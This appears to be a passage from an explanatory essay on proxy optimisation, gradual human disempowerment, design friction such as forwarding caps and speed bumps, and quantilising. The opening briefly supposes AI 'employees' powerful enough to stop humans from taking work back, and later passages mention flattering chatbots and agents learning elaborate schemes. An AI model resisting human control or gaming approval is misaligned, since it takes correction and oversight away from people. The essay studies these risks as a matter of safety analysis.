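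On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why that might stop being true. He imagined humans delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs would be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back. Counting the AIs, nearly everybody doing anything in the world would oppose taking it back. No present institution is close to this situation.

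There are smaller signs of dependence. Many developers withheld tasks from METR's second trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. The decline in junior jobs could also leave fewer experts in ten years. Both changes can be reversed if developers practise and firms hire, but rebuilding expertise takes years.

The ability to go back is itself an unmeasured feature. Richard Ngo's *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. It argues that efficiency's short-term gains are easy to count, while economic frameworks struggle to capture autonomy's longer-term value. Suppose an office keeps a few clerks who could run it without its software. They cost money every month but add nothing to output until the software fails. By the logic of the earlier theorem on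 incomplete measures, an organisation that maximises output per dollar will dismiss them. If many organisations do this, each could be right about its own savings while society loses its fallback.

### Missing rates and thresholds

None of these scenarios specifies how fast the loss would happen or how much delegation is too much. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step towards permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence. Delegating decisions to AI does not establish that the loss is permanent, because people may keep the right to overrule it, the option of replacing it, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The evidence would have to show how all of these stop working.

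They make a similar point about the gap between what AI can do and what people can control. There is no agreed way to measure either one. A widening gap may still leave an adequate safety margin, and a gap that stays the same may already be dangerous. The same problem applies to the measurability gap of Catalini and colleagues, since their model shows which way certain forces push but not how close the economy is to trouble.

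The available probability estimates are mostly personal judgements. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who believes there is a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. Nobody could calculate such a figure from the four scenarios.

Defenders can reply that a danger can be real even if nobody has identified its threshold. If the loss would be permanent, waiting to find the point of no return would mean waiting too long. That is a fair reason to study the problem and avoid steps that are hard to undo, but a much weaker reason to believe that the loss is likely.

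Kulveit and colleagues list thresholds among the open questions and suggest indicators to track in the meantime, including labour's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how complex laws have become. By their figures, labour's share in the United States was still stable when they wrote, so that indicator did not show that the process had begun.

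But they also reproduce a simplified economic model in which wages rise as AI spreads, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If that model is roughly right, good wages would offer little reassurance. The share of important decisions that people still make, and could still take back, would probably give an earlier warning.

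## Proposals to limit optimisation

Even a better measure can fail, so some writers prefer to restrain the optimiser. One way is early stopping, discussed earlier with the mathematical model. Others are to keep parts of life out of a system's reach, slow the system down, or have it accept less than the highest score.

### Open-ended environments and the freedom to be off

In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, Frischmann and Selinger ask whether readers would build a worldwide experience machine that gave everyone the greatest possible happiness at the lowest social cost. They would not build it themselves, because people disagree about what makes a life good and more than one answer is defensible. A society committed to pluralism has to leave people room to try different answers.

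In their view this takes two freedoms. The "freedom to be off" is the ability to live, at least some of the time, away from systems that monitor and steer people. Freedom from "engineered determinism" is the ability to live in surroundings that do not determine in advance what people will want and do. A public lawn allows this second freedom because people can play football on it, hold a protest or fall asleep. A park that adjusted its paths, lighting and music to keep each visitor's mood at a target level would not allow it, even if visitors enjoyed the park more.

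Frischmann and Selinger don't think a vote in favour of the machine would justify building it. People's preferences come partly from the surroundings they grew up in, and deferring to their choices makes sense only if they are able to choose. If they are, it seems wrong to Frischmann and Selinger to deny the next generation the same ability.

Frischmann and Selinger put the question to the philosopher Peter Singer, who disagreed with them. He regards democracy as a means to an end, and said that the best possible happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be worth more. They concede that the choice would be very hard if the only alternative were today's world, with all its misery, but they think that people can build much better worlds than today's without using the machine. That may be true, but Singer could make the same comparison with any world less happy than the machine's.

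Their proposal also has a practical advantage that a hedonist could accept, because an off switch can protect things nobody knows how to measure. A family that keeps phones away from the dinner table does not have to measure the conversation the phones would have displaced.

An off switch is of little use to someone who would lose income by using it. If an employer offers shifts only through an app, a worker who turns off the phone loses the shifts. That worker needs another way to get shifts, such as calling a manager, to be free to switch off. An employer that counts only costs has a reason to abolish that alternative.

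### Friction by design

Friction is any delay, effort or check that slows people down. In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, Frischmann and Benesch (2023) argue that governments should require some of it online. Their model is the speed bump, which makes fast driving uncomfortable but leaves the road open. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, npj Complexity, 2026) cites a study that linked speed humps to 53 to 60 per cent lower odds of injury or death among children struck by cars.

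A digital speed bump might make people think before they accept an online contract. Clicking "I agree" takes a second, while reading the terms takes so long that it would be irrational, so the click is weak evidence of consent. Frischmann and Benesch suggest that courts could refuse to enforce such contracts unless there is evidence that the customer thought about the main terms. A company might then display those terms and ask the customer a question about them. To compare designs like this one, Frischmann and Benesch ask what kind of drag each creates, how it changes people's behaviour, which feature produces it, what it is for, when it applies, and who decides.

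Garland, Benesch and colleagues classify frictions by whether users can see them, whether they depend on the content, and whether they add to users' control or reduce it. A prompt to reconsider a rude reply is visible and leaves the decision to the user. If a platform quietly slows any post that spreads too fast, users can't see the friction or override it.

They also look for lessons outside social media. Stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall so that traders have time to absorb the news. In schools of fish, false alarms about predators rarely spread beyond a few individuals, because each fish responds only to its nearest neighbours. A real predator alarms many fish at once, and then the whole school flees.

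The fish show how a limit on spreading can favour true information without anybody judging what is true. The limit works because many fish detect the same predator independently. Online, a true report may start with a single witness, while an organised group can post the same falsehood from a thousand accounts, so such a limit could sometimes favour the falsehood.

### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a law that slows down posts or messages would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that treat speech differently according to its content, and strike down almost all of them. They are much more lenient towards rules about the time, place and manner of speech. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld fines on Jehovah's Witnesses who had marched through a New Hampshire city without a parade licence. In 1989 it upheld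 a New York rule that required public concerts to use the city's sound system and technician.

Courts now use a test named after the 1989 case. The government must be able to justify the rule without referring to what anyone says. The rule must also be narrowly tailored to a significant public interest and leave people ample other ways to communicate. Frischmann and Benesch argue that many digital frictions would pass this test. A cap on forwarding, for instance, applies to messages regardless of their content.

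They also sketch bolder rules to see where the limits lie. One would delay all international internet traffic by five seconds. Another would deliver messages between close contacts immediately, but delay those between acquaintances by seconds and those between strangers by minutes. They admit that the five-second rule might fail even the lenient test, because the government would struggle to explain why it needed five seconds rather than two.

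Two senators proposed a bill to study frictions that apply regardless of content, such as screen-time alerts, and to turn the findings into regulations. The legal scholar Ellen Goodman suggested that the measures would probably not survive a First Amendment challenge. Platforms could also argue that the design of their software is speech.

A law's purpose also creates a difficulty, because under a 2015 Supreme Court decision a rule that looks neutral still counts as content-based if its justification depends on content. Frischmann and Benesch defend a forwarding cap partly as a way to reduce false information, which requires judging content. A legislature would probably be safer treating the cap like a noise limit and aiming only at the speed and volume of messages, but it would then have to show that these do harm regardless of content.

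### What the field evidence shows

Adding friction to sharing is promising partly because people often share without thinking. Gordon-Tapiero, Ohm and Ramaswami (2023) report that fewer than a quarter of Americans in one survey admitted to sharing content they knew was untrue, and that some people never consider accuracy before they share. If carelessness is much of the problem, a pause before sharing could help without anyone removing posts.

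WhatsApp began limiting forwarding in India after false rumours of child kidnapping led to lynchings in 2017 and 2018. It later extended the limits worldwide, and in 2020 it restricted messages that had already passed through five or more forwards to one chat at a time. According to Frischmann and Benesch, WhatsApp reported that the spread of such messages fell by 70 per cent. This figure doesn't measure accuracy. If a fifth of the messages were false beforehand, and the limit reduced the spread of true and false messages equally, a fifth would still be false afterwards, though people would see far fewer false messages.

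Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, changed its form for reporting suspicious people in 2016. Users who described someone's appearance had to give details such as clothing and hair, and could not continue if they gave only the person's race. Garland and colleagues say that the company found 75 per cent less racial profiling, but also a 50 per cent rise in abandoned reports. The company never published the study, although former employees confirmed it to the researchers. How much the rise in abandoned reports matters depends on how many people had abandoned reports before, and on whether the abandoned reports concerned real dangers.

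Twitter asked people who were about to share an unopened article if they wanted to read it first, and reported that the prompt led to more reading. Another prompt, about offensive replies, led many users to edit or drop them. Twitter ran both tests on its own service and had an interest in reporting good results, but prompts in academic experiments also made people less willing to share false headlines.

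These effects on individuals often shrink at the scale of a platform. Garland and colleagues describe research on Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. The notes greatly reduced sharing by people who saw them, but they came too late and reached too few people to meaningfully affect how far the posts spread. When Facebook ranked groups that repeatedly shared misinformation lower in its feed, engagement with their posts fell by 16 to 31 per cent, but the groups did not noticeably change how many low-quality links they posted.

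*Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) reports a simulation in which friction alone did not raise the average quality of posts, because it held back good and bad posts alike. Quality rose when the prompts also taught users to recognise good posts, and occasional prompts that included this teaching worked far better than heavy restrictions. *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing this in the field, with prompts that teach a platform's community standards.

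The case for delays before posting rests mainly on theory. In some models of opinion, people changing their minds more slowly prevents groups from polarising too early, but these models can't be used to work out how long Facebook should hold a comment. It is also unclear how long the effects of prompts last. Garland and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether accuracy reminders and labels work and whether people become used to them. Some frictions may backfire, since a warning about sensitive content can make a video more tempting.

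### Speed bumps for AI

In *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, a Speculative Friction interview, Frischmann applies the idea to AI. He wants pauses in only some exchanges. One of his examples is software that takes notes during a medical appointment. A doctor who accepts whatever it writes may stop using the expertise that the patient came for. A speed bump might require the doctor to record a diagnosis before seeing the software's suggestion. If this took 30 seconds per patient, it would add ten minutes to a day with 20 patients.

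He also worries that students who use chatbots for essays may lose skills or never develop them. Yet he would welcome a chatbot that translated legal terms into plain language, even though it would remove effort. So his aim is to get people to think, and slowness helps only when they use the extra time for that. He gives examples in the interview but no measurements.

### Satisficing and quantilising

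A program that makes choices can be designed to search less hard, which helps where slowing people down would not. The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for accepting a good enough option. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a related method, *quantilising*, in 2015. A quantiliser starts from a trusted source of options, such as the plans that competent people usually make. It ranks these by the proxy, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of them at random.

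Suppose a company's planners could produce 1,000 delivery plans, all equally likely. For 999 of them, the true value equals the proxy score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The last plan exploits a loophole and scores 200, but its true value is −1,000. The table shows the average true value under each rule, and what that average would be if all 1,000 plans were ordinary.

| Rule | With the loophole | Without it |
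|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score | −1,000 | 100 |
| Quantilise, top 1% | −10 | 99.5 |
| Quantilise, top 10% | 84 | 95 |
| Quantilise, top 50% | 73 | 75 |
| Pick any plan at random | 49 | 50 |

Choosing from the top 10 per cent loses 5 points when there is no loophole, and cuts the chance of disaster from 100 per cent to 1 per cent when there is one. A satisficer that accepts the first plan scoring at least 90 does equally well if the plans arrive in random order. But if its search finds the highest-scoring plans first, it accepts the loophole plan, which scores above 90. Satisficing defines which options are acceptable but not how to choose among them.

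Quantilising therefore comes with a guarantee that satisficing lacks. If $P(x)$ is the chance that the trusted source produces option $x$, the quantiliser picks it with probability

$$Q(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q}$$

if $x$ is in the top fraction, and never otherwise. (*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a fuller definition that covers ties.) No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so the average damage is at most $1/q$ times what the trusted source would cause. With $q = 0.1$, that is ten times. Nobody has to identify the loophole in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

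The same paper raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. The guarantee is weak if the planners often use the loophole. A quantiliser also can't pick a brilliant plan that no planner would produce. Someone has to choose $q$, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns. Risk also builds up over repeated choices. A program that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

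*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) explores another alternative, an agent that aims to meet targets on several criteria instead of maximising any of them. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation as an inefficient safeguard, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, even where there is nothing to exploit. The paper presents limiting how far ahead an agent plans as more promising. Developers would use approval of each step to guide the agent during training and not reward it for distant outcomes, so that it has no incentive to learn elaborate schemes. This has worked in experiments with language-model agents, though approval is itself a proxy, as the flattering chatbots showed.

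### The case against friction

The small delays caused by friction add up. If 100 million people each wait ten seconds a day, they lose about 278,000 hours daily. Designers who remove steps from a checkout page save people time, and anyone who wants to add steps should have to show that the benefit outweighs the lost time.

The burden also falls unevenly. Frischmann and Benesch quote the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who points out that speed bumps are harder on people with cheap shock absorbers, on cyclists who weren't speeding, and on ambulances. Online puzzles that block bots can shut out people with visual or cognitive disabilities. A rich person can pay an assistant to fill in forms, but somebody with two jobs has to find time to do it.

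This matters most when people need something they are owed. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants are entitled to a benefit, and a complicated form makes 20 per cent of them and half of the other 100 give up. The form stops 50 improper claims but also keeps 180 people from money they are entitled to. An agency that counted only spending would record all 230 as savings. Some economists defend such hurdles on the theory that only people in real need will bother, but illness, poor literacy and long working hours make forms harder for many of those in the greatest need. Prior authorisation raises the same concern.

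Friction also gives power to whoever chooses it. Frischmann and Benesch note that turning on location services on the iPhone took one touch of a green button, while turning them off brought up a warning and a second step in red. Companies make subscriptions hard to cancel for similar reasons. A government that could slow messages between strangers would slow calls to protest as well as rumours, and newcomers without an audience would suffer more than established broadcasters. Research on parental controls found that children often resented restrictions imposed without explanation, and adults may well feel the same about a platform that tells them to reflect.

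A company cannot easily add friction on its own, because users may switch to a rival that doesn't have it. Facebook has already weakened one change that made people open the app less often. This supports regulation if the friction is good, but a law would also make bad friction harder to escape.

### Frictions that survive the objections

Most of these objections don't apply to a cap on mass forwarding. It barely affects someone sending family photos, treats all content alike, and still lets a determined user forward the message one chat at a time. It will delay some genuine warnings, so it is easier to defend where emergency services have their own channels. Blanket delays at borders or between strangers are much harder to defend, because they slow every message they cover to stop a few.

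The case for friction that people choose for themselves is also strong. Some people install apps such as One Sec to interrupt their own scrolling, and can delete them if they change their minds. Where a company sets the friction, a rule that opting out must be as easy as opting in would limit the company's power to steer its users. Such a rule would have removed the iPhone's extra step while leaving people free to decide whether to share their location.

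An organisation should usually bear the delay when it is about to take something away from a person. Medicare's pilot does this by requiring a clinician to review refusals but not approvals, although its payments for refusals encourage the opposite. Rules could similarly require a benefits office to check the records it already holds before asking a claimant for documents. Nearly every objection applies to hurdles that make the claimant do this work.

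Prompts to read or reflect are easy enough to try, but a platform should withhold them from a random group of users and drop any prompt that stops working. Quantilising makes most sense for occasional decisions with large possible losses, where an organisation has a good record of acceptable choices to draw on. A navigation app can safely recommend the faster of two ordinary streets without quantilising.
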